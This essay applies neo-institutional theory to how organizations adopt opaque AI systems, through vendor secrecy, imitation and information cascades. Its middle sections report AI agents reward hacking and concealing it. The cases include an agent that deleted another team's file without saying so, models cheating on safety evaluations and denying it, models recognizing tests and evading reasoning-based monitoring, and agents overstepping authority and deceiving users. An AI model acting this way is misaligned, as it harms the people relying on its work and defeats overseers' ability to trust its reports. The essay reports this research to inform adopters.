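# How organizations come to depend on AI systems before their risks are understood: a neo-institutional account

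## Why do organizations in the same field come to adopt the same things?

Proponents of neo-institutional theory, which emerged in the sociology of organizations in the late 1970s, argue that organizations often adopt a structure, policy or technology because peers, authorities and professions regard it as proper, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. They developed the idea by studying schools, hospitals, publishers and city governments. The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence because government agencies and firms are adopting AI systems quickly, and an organization may come to rely on such a system before anyone there knows how it fails. One explanation for this rapid adoption is that adopters can see that AI is useful. Another is that they adopt it because others regard it as proper. The two explanations lead to different predictions about who adopts AI, when, and what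 happens if the results disappoint.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), the best-known statement of the theory, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked what makes organizations so similar. Other scholars had mostly been trying to explain why organizations differ. DiMaggio had studied cultural institutions in nineteenth-century New England and Powell the American book trade, and both had seen a varied set of organizations settle into a few standard forms. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, describes similar conformity among students at Yale in 1979, when Powell had just started teaching there. Students who came to campus in jeans and vivid colours would change into white shirts and navy jackets before their interviews with consulting firms.

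The iron cage of the title comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who used the image for a rational, bureaucratic order that people had built and could no longer leave. Weber thought competition between firms was the main force behind it. DiMaggio and Powell argued that this was no longer true. Organizations had already become bureaucratic, yet they kept growing more alike, and their changes seemed to be driven less and less by competition or a need for efficiency. DiMaggio and Powell thought the state and the professions had become the main forces.

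### Two ways of growing alike

The theory is about organizational fields. A field is the set of organizations that together make up one area of activity, including producers, suppliers, customers, regulators and professional bodies. A hospital's field includes other hospitals, the firms that sell it scanners, the insurers that pay it, the health ministry and the medical associations. Researchers have to establish that a field exists before they can study it. DiMaggio and Powell looked for four signs: organizations interact more, clear patterns of dominance and coalition appear, each organization has more information to handle, and all of them become aware that they are part of a common enterprise.

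Isomorphism is the process by which organizations in one field become alike. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, describe its two forms. Competitive isomorphism comes from economic rivalry, in which features spread because they make organizations more efficient by reducing waste or lowering costs. Institutional isomorphism comes from the search for legitimacy, which is the general view that an organization's actions are proper and expected for an organization of its kind. A feature then spreads because an organization without it looks odd, backward or negligent to people whose support it needs. The industry is a wide enough unit for studying competition, but legitimacy also depends on regulators, funders and professional bodies, so the theory uses the wider notion of a field.

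Both forms can affect the same practice at different times. According to DiMaggio and Powell, early adopters of an innovation usually want better performance, but once it has spread past a certain threshold, adopting it brings legitimacy rather than improvement. Their main illustration was research by Lynne Zucker and Pamela Tolbert on civil-service reform in American cities. In the early years, a city's size, its immigrant population and the strength of its reform movement largely predicted whether it would reform. Later, these traits predicted nothing, and cities reformed because a proper city government was by then expected to have a civil service. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it. If the first cities had shown that the new rules worked, later cities of every kind would have had good reason to follow, and the correlation would also have disappeared.

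In a later lecture, also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) specified which cases the theory covers. Where competition is fierce and selection depends on performance, organizations in the same niche will become similar for that reason alone, so a firm that adopts a good tool in such a market is not a counterexample. The institutional account applies where selection is weaker and the field is well structured. It also requires at least one of three further conditions: the organizations answer to common sources of regulation, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or professions are active in them.

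The theory also does not require managers to be foolish or insincere. DiMaggio and Powell granted that managers often want to make their organizations more efficient. They were interested in why some options strike a manager as reasonable while others never come up. They also saw that an organization can benefit from resembling its peers, because it is then easier to deal with, attracts career-minded staff, and fits the categories that funders use when they award grants and contracts. A practice may therefore do nothing for the work and still be a sensible choice for the organization, which makes the contrast between usefulness and legitimacy less clear than it first appears.

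### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

The 1983 paper identifies three sources of institutional isomorphism. One is coercive pressure, which comes from law or from those an organization depends on for money, permission or business. Nonprofit organizations, for example, keep accounts and hire accountants to meet the requirements of tax law. Coercive pressure can also be much milder than a law. Free schools in the United States were opposed to formal hierarchy, but came under strain because they needed someone with the title of principal to negotiate with the school district.

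Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy other organizations when it is unclear what works. When Japan's government set out to modernize in the late nineteenth century, it sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France, the navy and postal service in Britain, and banking in the United States. Copying saves effort, since looking at other people's solutions may turn up a workable one. The organization being copied may not know about it or want it.

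Heugens and Lander use Haunschild and Miner's typology of imitation, in which an organization may copy the largest or most successful members of its field, whatever most others are doing, or practices that seem to have turned out well elsewhere. This last kind of imitation is close to ordinary learning. An organization that does it carefully would be hard to distinguish from one that adopts a tool because it works, so evidence of imitation is not necessarily evidence for the institutional account.

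Normative pressure comes from professional training, networks and standards of competent practice. People who have the same degrees and go to the same association meetings tend to see the same problems and choose the same remedies, wherever they work. DiMaggio and Powell cite a study of Wisconsin school superintendents whose backgrounds and outlooks were so alike that the researchers could find no pattern in who advanced further.

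In practice, these pressures mix. WNET, New York's public television station, relied on government money, and Harrison recounts that budget cuts under the Reagan administration left it anxious not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised a more top-down structure of the kind commercial companies used. DiMaggio and Powell report that the station's managers had little faith that the new structure was more efficient, and some of the new divisions duplicated each other's work. But the managers were confident that corporate sponsors and potential partners would see the change as a sign that the station had become businesslike. Dependence, imitation and professional advice all pushed the station toward the new structure, and it would be hard to say how much each contributed. DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged that their types are analytical and that researchers cannot always separate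 them in a real case.

The coercive type has drawn the sharpest criticism. Resource dependence theory, which holds that organizations do what those who control their resources want, already explains why a charity complies when its funder would otherwise withdraw the money. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, argued that institutional theory has little to add in such cases, and Powell put this criticism first in his list of what he and DiMaggio would say if they had to review their own paper today. Tolbert and Zucker recommended looking for institutional effects where no powerful actor is compelling adoption and the material benefits are hard to calculate. That seems methodologically right. For practical purposes, the source of the pressure may matter less, since a funder's demand can spread an untested system whichever theory explains it.

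### When the likeness should be strongest

DiMaggio and Powell turned the three pressures into twelve hypotheses, six about single organizations and six about whole fields, all of which assume other things are equal. They left the testing to others but suggested measuring convergence by the standard deviation of a chosen trait across a field's members, which should fall as the members become more alike.

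The more one organization relies on another, the more it can be expected to resemble it in structure, climate and behaviour. One reason is that an organization has less power to refuse another that it needs. The other is that a service supplier, once chosen, learns the task and the customer, which gives it an advantage over rivals who bid later.

Organizations in a field should become more alike when their resources are centralized. An organization with a single source of money, staff or legitimacy has to accept whatever that source demands, so when a whole field draws on one source, or on several similar ones, its members all face much the same demands. Frequent dealings with the state should also make a field more uniform, because officials care about formal rules and often set standards for an entire industry.

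The next group of hypotheses concerns uncertainty. When people in an organization do not know which methods will achieve its goals, they will model it on organizations they believe to be successful. Ambiguous goals should also lead to copying, for two reasons. An organization that cannot point to agreed results has to rely on appearing legitimate. And if its members avoid conflict by not discussing their disagreements about goals, copying another organization is easier than doing an analysis that would revive the conflict.

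DiMaggio and Powell expected a sharp rise in uncertainty about technology to make a whole field converge faster, after a short period of experimentation. They reasoned partly that new organizations, which might have introduced something different, lack standing and make up for it by imitating established practice. DiMaggio and Powell also expected faster convergence when few alternative models are visible, with a tipping point after which the dominant form spreads more quickly. Of all their hypotheses, these apply most obviously to AI, which many of its buyers do not understand.

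If professionalization makes organizations more alike, those that hire on academic credentials and whose managers are active in trade and professional associations should look more like their peers. Fields where credentials are universal and associations are active should be more uniform, as should fields with a settled ranking of leaders and followers. In a later review that pooled existing studies, Heugens and Lander found strong support for mimetic pressure but mixed support for the other two pressures.

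### Myth, ceremony and value

The idea that adoption can bring legitimacy without performance came from an article published six years earlier. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, began with formal structure, the official blueprint of departments, positions, programmes and policies. Researchers kept finding that people in organizations broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and ran inspections too vague to control anything. Sociologists in Weber's tradition assumed that organizations had such blueprints because they were the best way to coordinate complicated work. If the blueprints often fail to do that, their popularity needs another explanation.

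Meyer and Rowan argued that modern societies supply organizations with ready-made parts, such as the personnel department, the research unit or the safety programme, which an organization must include to be taken seriously. They called the beliefs behind these parts, which need not be false, myths. A myth in their sense presents a social purpose as a technical matter and specifies the appropriate means of pursuing it. It is also so well established that no single organization has much say over it. People then accept the means as legitimate without checking how they affect the work.

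One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is economic modelling. Large organizations employ economists and commission econometric analyses, which help win over investors and customers even if "no one may read, understand, or believe them". After a failure, managers can also use the analyses to show that they followed prudent procedures. Meyer and Rowan counted technologies among the myths too, and their 1977 list already included data processing. Using such techniques, they wrote, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", apart from any efficiency the techniques may have.

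Meyer and Rowan therefore proposed that organizations which build socially approved elements into their formal structure gain legitimacy, resources and better chances of survival. They thought this applied less where outsiders can easily judge the output, since a market often develops there and efficiency often decides who succeeds. It applied more to schools, research units and government bureaucracies, whose methods vary and whose results are hard to appraise. They also noted that powerful organizations help write the rules that others must follow. Car makers, for instance, try to shape public opinion about what makes a car desirable, the legal standards for a satisfactory one, and the liability rules that courts apply.

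Scholars disagree about what happens inside an organization after it adopts such a structure. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling, a gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does. DiMaggio and Powell thought that real internal change would usually accompany ceremonial adoption. A structure is institutionalized when people take it for granted as effective and necessary, and Tolbert and Zucker found it hard to see how people could keep doing so if everyone knows that the structure has no effect on behaviour. They also questioned the assumption that adopting a structure for show takes few resources, and found no evidence for it.

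The sociologist Philip Selznick gave an earlier explanation of why people hold on to such structures. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), Selznick defined institutionalizing a thing as giving it a value "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand", which is the best-known part of the book's argument, according to AcaWiki's summary. Selznick's test was expendability, meaning whether people will discard a structure when it becomes less efficient. They will if it is only a tool, but they will defend it if they have come to prize it because it meets personal or group needs. Heugens and Lander point out that Selznick was writing mainly about how an organization becomes an institution in its own right, whereas later theorists looked at rules in its surroundings. DiMaggio and Powell nevertheless borrowed Selznick's phrase to describe how an innovation can gain this kind of value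 as it spreads.

### Adoption, institutionalization and entrenchment

Three conditions of a practice or technology are easily confused. The simplest is adoption, in which an organization buys or builds a system or formally takes up a practice. Its staff may then use it heavily or hardly at all, and may drop it within the year.

Institutionalization is the process by which people come to take a practice for granted. Tolbert and Zucker complained that most researchers treat it as either present or absent, and proposed a sequence of three stages instead. In the first, habitualization, a few organizations work out their own solutions to a problem and write them into their procedures. Others may copy these solutions, but nobody feels obliged to. In the second, objectification, decision-makers across a field begin to agree that the practice is valuable, often with the help of champions who name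 a general problem and present the practice as its solution. Tolbert and Zucker placed quality circles (small groups of workers who meet to improve production) at this stage in 1994, and remarked that many such practices turn out to be fads. In the third, sedimentation, the practice has spread to nearly everyone it was meant for and has outlasted the people who introduced it. Tolbert and Zucker's examples of this stage include academic tenure and drinks service on aeroplanes.

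Tolbert and Zucker thought a practice was likely to become fully institutionalized only if opposition was weak, its promoters kept supporting it, and it had a strong positive correlation with the results people wanted. A practice with a weaker correlation may keep spreading for some time, particularly when its effects are hard to demonstrate.

Entrenchment is the state in which a system stays in place despite evidence against it, because removing it would be too difficult or expensive, or seems unthinkable. Institutionalization can entrench a system, since few people propose to abolish what they regard as necessary. Practical difficulty can also entrench a system on its own. An agency may be stuck with a records system that everybody there dislikes because moving the records would take years. An airline, by contrast, could stop serving drinks tomorrow with little technical difficulty, however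 firmly passengers expect them. The distinction matters for reversing an adoption, because better evidence may change people's minds about a practice they have taken for granted, but it does not reduce the work of replacing a system.

### The theory applied to AI

Scholars of information systems were using these ideas before the current wave of AI. In 2004, for example, Gosain asked whether enterprise information systems, the large software packages that run a company's accounts and operations, were the new iron cage.

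Larsen (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*, applied the theory directly to AI, asking why it gains acceptance in some fields and meets resistance in others. Larsen borrows from Zietsma and colleagues the idea that a field moves between states: emerging or aligning, fragmented, contested, or established. A field's state depends on how far its members share the same assumptions and how developed its institutional infrastructure is, meaning its laws, standards, certification schemes and associations. Larsen adds the state of the technology, which is assessed by its technical maturity (including accuracy and the existence of standards), the quality and sensitivity of the data, and the system's autonomy. Autonomy covers both what the system can do without a person and how much harm follows if it errs.

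Larsen concludes that a field with little institutional infrastructure can move fast but is more likely to become contested, and that most fields taking up AI were in that position. Technology tends to develop faster than law, a mismatch known as the pacing problem. Larsen also distinguishes the legitimacy of a component from that of the arrangement around it, using facial recognition in the United States as an illustration. A cloud-based service may be acceptable as a product because it meets a set level of accuracy, while its use by a particular institution still needs much broader acceptance.

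Larsen's scheme classifies fields but does not measure how much of any organization's adoption came from imitation, law or professional norms. It also gives performance a larger role than the founding papers did. Larsen expects legitimacy to be higher where a system is accurate, reliable and covered by standards, and suggests that AI may need extensive experimentation before it spreads widely and wins acceptance. The 1983 threshold argument allows for the opposite order, in which a technology spreads because respected organizations have it, and testing comes later or never. Which order holds for AI depends a good deal on how much adopters can learn about a system before they commit to it.

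## What do organizations not know about the AI systems they adopt?

An AI system is opaque when its adopter cannot find out how it reaches its outputs, how its developer made it or when it fails. Opacity has several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another. In 2016, when a typical machine-learning system was a classifier such as a spam filter, Jenna Burrell drew up a widely used list of three causes. First, companies and governments keep some algorithms secret, to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming them. Second, most people cannot read code, so they cannot understand an algorithm even after its owner publishes it. Third, some systems combine so many variables at once that even an expert with full access cannot follow the calculation.

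All of this applies to the large AI models that agencies and firms now buy. Since Burrell wrote, makers' ignorance of how customers use their products has also become important. The maker of a spam filter knew that customers would use it to filter spam, but the maker of a general-purpose model sells the same product for drafting letters, writing software and sorting intelligence reports, and often does not know which of these a customer is doing.

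### The model's workings

A large language model consists of billions of numbers that the developer sets through training rather than by hand. As the model processes text, it produces more long lists of numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the model can read all these numbers, but they are not labeled with what they represent. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent.

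The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent years trying to break models into understandable parts and describe how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on particular safety problems. These teams can inspect their own companies' models freely. A vendor therefore has no full explanation of its model to give a customer who asks for one.

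Partial explanations have improved, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together and rewarded for accurate rebuilding. This requires the description to carry some information about the activation, but the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. The descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. When the researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. Independent methods supported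 the finding. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such descriptions in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An explanation of an AI system's decision can also be plausible but false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability research to brain imaging in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance. Several popular interpretability methods likewise produce sensible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a vendor's tool gives a reason why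 the system rejected an application, the reason's plausibility is weak evidence that it is the real one. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing such explanations against explicit alternatives, as one would any other statistical estimate.

Researchers at the company Goodfire are more optimistic. They argue that a network's individual units, its neurons, are easier to interpret than most people assumed, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that summarizes their work. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons responded to a single kind of context that the researchers could name. If this holds generally, models may be easier to understand than the two teams' change of course suggests. But outsiders cannot tell whether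 the techniques apply to the leading laboratories' models, because the laboratories do not publish their designs.

### The vendor's secrets

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by academic researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about areas such as data, computing power and testing. The average score was about 40 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some of the criteria and added new companies, so the fall does not prove that any particular developer became more secretive. Developers were least open about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This range suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice, although IBM may have less to lose from disclosure than companies competing to build the most capable model.

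Outside experts can sometimes negotiate better access, but they may not be free to share what they learn. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers, which is a legitimate reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the report had been redacted, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Ordinary customers have less bargaining power than METR and will usually see less.

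### The adopter's lack of expertise

Disclosure helps only people who can use it. A procurement officer reading a vendor's long safety report has to work out which of the tests resemble the agency's own work and what a good score on them would mean.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's observation that people often misread the original chart. A model with an eight-hour horizon would fail at half of eight-hour tasks, and most of the tasks behind the figure come from software, where a computer can check the answer. A manager might still conclude from the figure that the model can do a day's work unsupervised.

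In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete with figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is a commentator and derived the estimates by converting scores from another index, so the exact ratios should be treated with caution. But even a much smaller gap would matter to an organization choosing a system based on its benchmark results.

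A large bank can hire people who know to ask about this, but a town council or a small clinic usually cannot, and will probably rely on the vendor, a consultant or the example of similar organizations.

### The vendor's ignorance of use

In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played in a deadly strike in Iran. He presumably had good reason to find out. A vendor may know little about how a customer uses its model when the work is secret or when another company has built the model into a product.

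Vendors have some knowledge of how their systems are used. Anthropic has a team that studies how people use Claude at scale, and its *Societal Impacts* page describes a study in which nearly 81,000 users explained how they use AI and their hopes and fears about it. Such research describes common uses well but reveals much less about an unusual use by a single customer, which may be where an error would do the most damage.

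This leaves a gap in testing that both parties may miss. The vendor tests for the uses it foresees. The customer knows the actual use but may assume the vendor's tests covered it.

### Behaviour that is hard to predict

AI systems behave differently enough that an adopter cannot rely on general experience to know what to expect from a particular one. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat on ordinary work, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Across 25 scenarios,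 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

A model's maker is a poor guide to how often it cheats. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although Gray Swan dates their releases less than a week apart. A buyer who has had good results with one model therefore cannot assume that another from the same maker will behave as well. The buyer also cannot easily check whether the scenarios resemble its own work, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private. This is a sensible way to keep them out of training data, but it makes the test less transparent as well as more reliable.

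More capable models do not seem to be more honest either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems under clear rules. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers suspect training methods. Models also failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and when a user challenged them, fewer than half described the rule-breaking as wrong. Asking a system whether it did the job properly is therefore a poor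 check, though it is the easiest one for a customer without technical staff.

Cheating also makes test results less reliable. As AISI points out, a model that completes a difficult task may appear to have a capability when it only exploited a flaw in the task. Staff at the US standards agency, NIST, looked for such cases in old test records and found agents that had passed by using information the test designers never meant them to have. They warned that their search could have missed some cases.

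Measurement is also getting harder because evaluators are running out of sufficiently difficult tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. METR wrote that a more confident judgment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had harder tasks. They report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also tried tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks need human graders, who are slow and may disagree. Much office work is more like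 these tasks than like software tasks that can be checked automatically.

### When testing can replace an explanation

An opaque system may still be reliable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often has to rely on such treatments, and that careful validation of a medical AI system may therefore matter more than an explanation of it. A system may also do serious harm even if anyone can understand it. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts partly by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, which is simple enough to do by hand. This often gave the wrong debt for people with irregular earnings, and the government used it to pursue hundreds of thousands of people for money. Knowing how the calculation worked made the error easier to identify but did not prevent it.

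Testing is a good substitute for explanation when an organization has many similar cases and can soon find out whether each output was right. A firm that uses AI to read printed invoices does not have to understand the network, because it can learn most of what it needs to know by comparing a few thousand results with the originals.

Rare failures are harder to rule out by testing. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it handles *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So after 300 faultless trials, a tester can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agency that decides 100,000 cases a year could still make nearly 1,000 errors. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 faultless trials, and someone would have to know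 the right answer to every one. For failures that are both rare and catastrophic, no practical number of trials may be enough.

The calculation also depends on the system behaving in use as it did in the test. Nanda and colleagues recount how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognizing them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Even a limited understanding of the model's workings showed that the outcome tests were misleading. Few customers could have discovered this, because it required access to the model's activations.

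Conditions can change after deployment too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An organization that tests one agent and then deploys fifty together has not tested how they behave as a group.

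Updates raise a similar problem, because an organization's evidence is about the old version. Its method of checking the model may also stop working. Many organizations can supervise a model only by reading its outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A customer who upgraded for better performance would also have acquired a model that was harder to monitor.

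Continued monitoring can make up for some of these limits. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's collection, includes 25 incidents in which an agent overstepped its authority and deceived its user. No agent in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is encouraging, but the collection includes only incidents that people detected. Monitoring also requires the adopter to keep the logs and have someone who can read them.

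How much an organization can learn about a system before committing to it depends heavily on the task. Opacity can create the uncertainty about means and ends that DiMaggio and Powell expected to lead organizations to copy one another. The means are uncertain because the adopter cannot establish how well the system does the job. The ends can become uncertain too, because when nobody can readily judge the quality of a system's advice, managers may start to value its speed or volume, which they can measure, and forget why they wanted it. On this theory, copying should be weaker in tasks like invoice processing, where errors soon become apparent, and stronger in policy advice or the assessment of complicated cases, where an organization may find it much easier to learn what its peers have bought than whether it works.

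## How does copying spread AI systems that few adopters have tested?

An organization that cannot judge an AI system for itself can still look at what others have done. Haunschild and Miner distinguish three forms of imitation: frequency imitation (copying what is common), trait imitation (copying large, successful or prestigious organizations) and outcome imitation (copying what seems to have turned out well).

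Copying what most hospitals or the most famous ones have bought takes much less information than copying what has worked. A hospital manager can count a system's adopters by reading the trade press, and can check the most famous hospital's website to see what it uses. To copy on outcomes, the manager has to know how the system performed in other hospitals and whether it caused their results. The system's opacity makes both hard to find out. The other hospitals may not have noticed its errors, or may have kept quiet about them, and they may have used an older version or used it for a different task. These problems don't make it harder to count adopters or to see what the leaders bought.

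Haunschild's research on corporate acquisitions supports the argument. Companies choosing an investment bank to help them buy another firm could learn from the prices earlier buyers had paid. A Stanford University release reports that when the target was hard to value or the banker's skill was hard to judge, they learned less from other firms' outcomes and gave more weight to how many firms used a bank. Buyers of AI may find it even harder to learn from earlier buyers, since they often have no figure like a purchase price to look up.

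Copying can also explain choices that costs alone do not. According to *Intra- and Inter-organizational Imitative Behavior*, a study of how Japanese firms set up operations abroad, later entrants tended to follow the patterns of earlier ones. Adding imitation to a standard economic model of transaction costs explained significantly more of the firms' choices.

Earlier research summarized in *Follow the leader (or not)* found that firms are more likely to be copied if they are large, high in status or performing well. But such firms may also find it easier to make AI work, and a small firm that buys the same system as a large bank does not get the bank's data or engineers. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), based on organizations' use of ChatGPT, links earlier adoption to size and intangible assets, and warns against equating adoption with immediate gains in productivity.

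### A cascade among careful buyers

Following the crowd can mislead even buyers who reason well. An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which people follow earlier choosers and disregard their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how a cascade can start among people who have no desire to conform.

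Suppose housing agencies decide, one after another, whether to buy the same AI system for screening applications. Buying and refusing are equally likely to be right. Each agency runs its own small trial, which points to the right choice 60% of the time. It can see earlier agencies' choices but not their trial results. If an agency's evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

The first agency has only its own trial to go on, so it follows the result. The second agency can work out that result from the first agency's choice. If its own trial gave the same result, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and it decides by coin toss.

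Suppose the first two agencies have both bought the system. The third knows that the first trial was favourable and that the second probably was. Before considering its own trial, it should put the chance that the system is worth buying at about 63%. An unfavourable trial lowers this only to 53%, so the agency buys anyway. The fourth agency learns nothing from that purchase, because the third would have bought whatever its trial had found. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later agency. The hundredth agency sees 99 purchases, but they reflect the results of two trials at most.

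If the system is a bad buy, a wrong cascade eventually begins about 37% of the time. The first agency buys the system if its trial is misleading, which has a probability of 0.4. The second then buys if its own trial is also misleading (0.4), or if its trial is correct but the coin lands the wrong way (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The chance that a wrong cascade has begun after two choices is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The chance that both agencies have correctly refused is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. In the remaining 24% of cases they have chosen differently, and the third agency starts afresh. This repeats until a cascade begins, so the long-run chance of a wrong one is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 0.37. The figures are the same if the system is a good buy and the agencies wrongly refuse it, so copying can keep a whole field from adopting a useful tool as easily as it can spread a bad one.

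An agency that ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching its peers has reduced its error by only about three percentage points. If the agencies instead pooled the results of 11 independent trials and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 25% of the time, and with 101 trials only about 2%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of the field, shows that in the simple model, people who see only each other's actions get less than half of the improvement they would get from seeing all the evidence, however accurate their private evidence is.

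A slightly better-informed leader can make things worse. If the first agency's trial is right 61% of the time and everyone knows it, the second agency and all later ones should defer to it. The whole field then relies on one trial and is right 61% of the time, compared with 63% when all the agencies are equally well informed. Had the better-informed agency gone second, it would have followed its own trial, and the agencies after it would have had two results to learn from instead of one. This gives some reason to worry about trait imitation even when the prominent organization does know more, though following it is a good idea if it knows a great deal more.

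The model leaves out several things that would help real buyers. Its agencies never learn from using the system, whereas a real agency might discover within a month that its screening tool did not work and tell its neighbours. The model also gives every agency the same needs. If needs vary, a peer's choice is weaker evidence, and cascades should start later and less often. Finally, each agency can only buy or refuse. Cascades need not form when people can choose how much to adopt and others can see exactly how much they chose, because each choice then continues to reveal some of what the chooser knows. A press release announcing that a bank "uses AI" does not show the extent of use, since it could describe a trial with ten staff or a system that handles every loan.

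There is some evidence of cascades outside the model. The 2021 survey cites research on free software at the download site CNET, where downloads dropped steeply as a program fell in the popularity ranking. The researchers favoured cascades over several other explanations. The survey also cites transplant patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. These were individuals making fairly simple choices. A government department has more time and staff to investigate a system, although it may also need more people to agree that the purchase looks reasonable.

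### Evidence from the same demonstration

The calculation for 101 trials assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one misleading result does not make another more likely. Organizations buying AI may break this assumption without realizing it, because they attend the same vendor's demonstration, read the same benchmark scores, or hire consultants who have done both. If the demonstration makes the system look better than it is, it misleads all of them.

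Suppose that 20 of the 101 agencies skip their own trials and rely on the same demonstration, which is also right 60% of the time. When the demonstration is wrong, the other 81 have to overcome 20 wrong votes, and they usually fail. The majority's overall error rate rises from about 2% to about 27%. If half the agencies rely on the demonstration, the majority is wrong about 40% of the time, which is as often as a single agency.

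| How the choice is made | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| One agency follows its own trial | 40% |
| Each agency sees earlier choices, in the long run | 37% |
| Majority of 11 independent trials | 25% |
| Majority of 101 independent trials | 2% |
| Majority of 101 agencies, 20 relying on one demonstration | 27% |
| Majority of 101 agencies, half relying on one demonstration | 40% |

If more than one-sixth of the agencies in a large field rely on the same demonstration, a simple majority will nearly always follow it, even when it is wrong. Someone who knew which agencies had shared their evidence could count the demonstration once and recover most of the benefit of the other trials, but an outsider who sees only a list of customers cannot.

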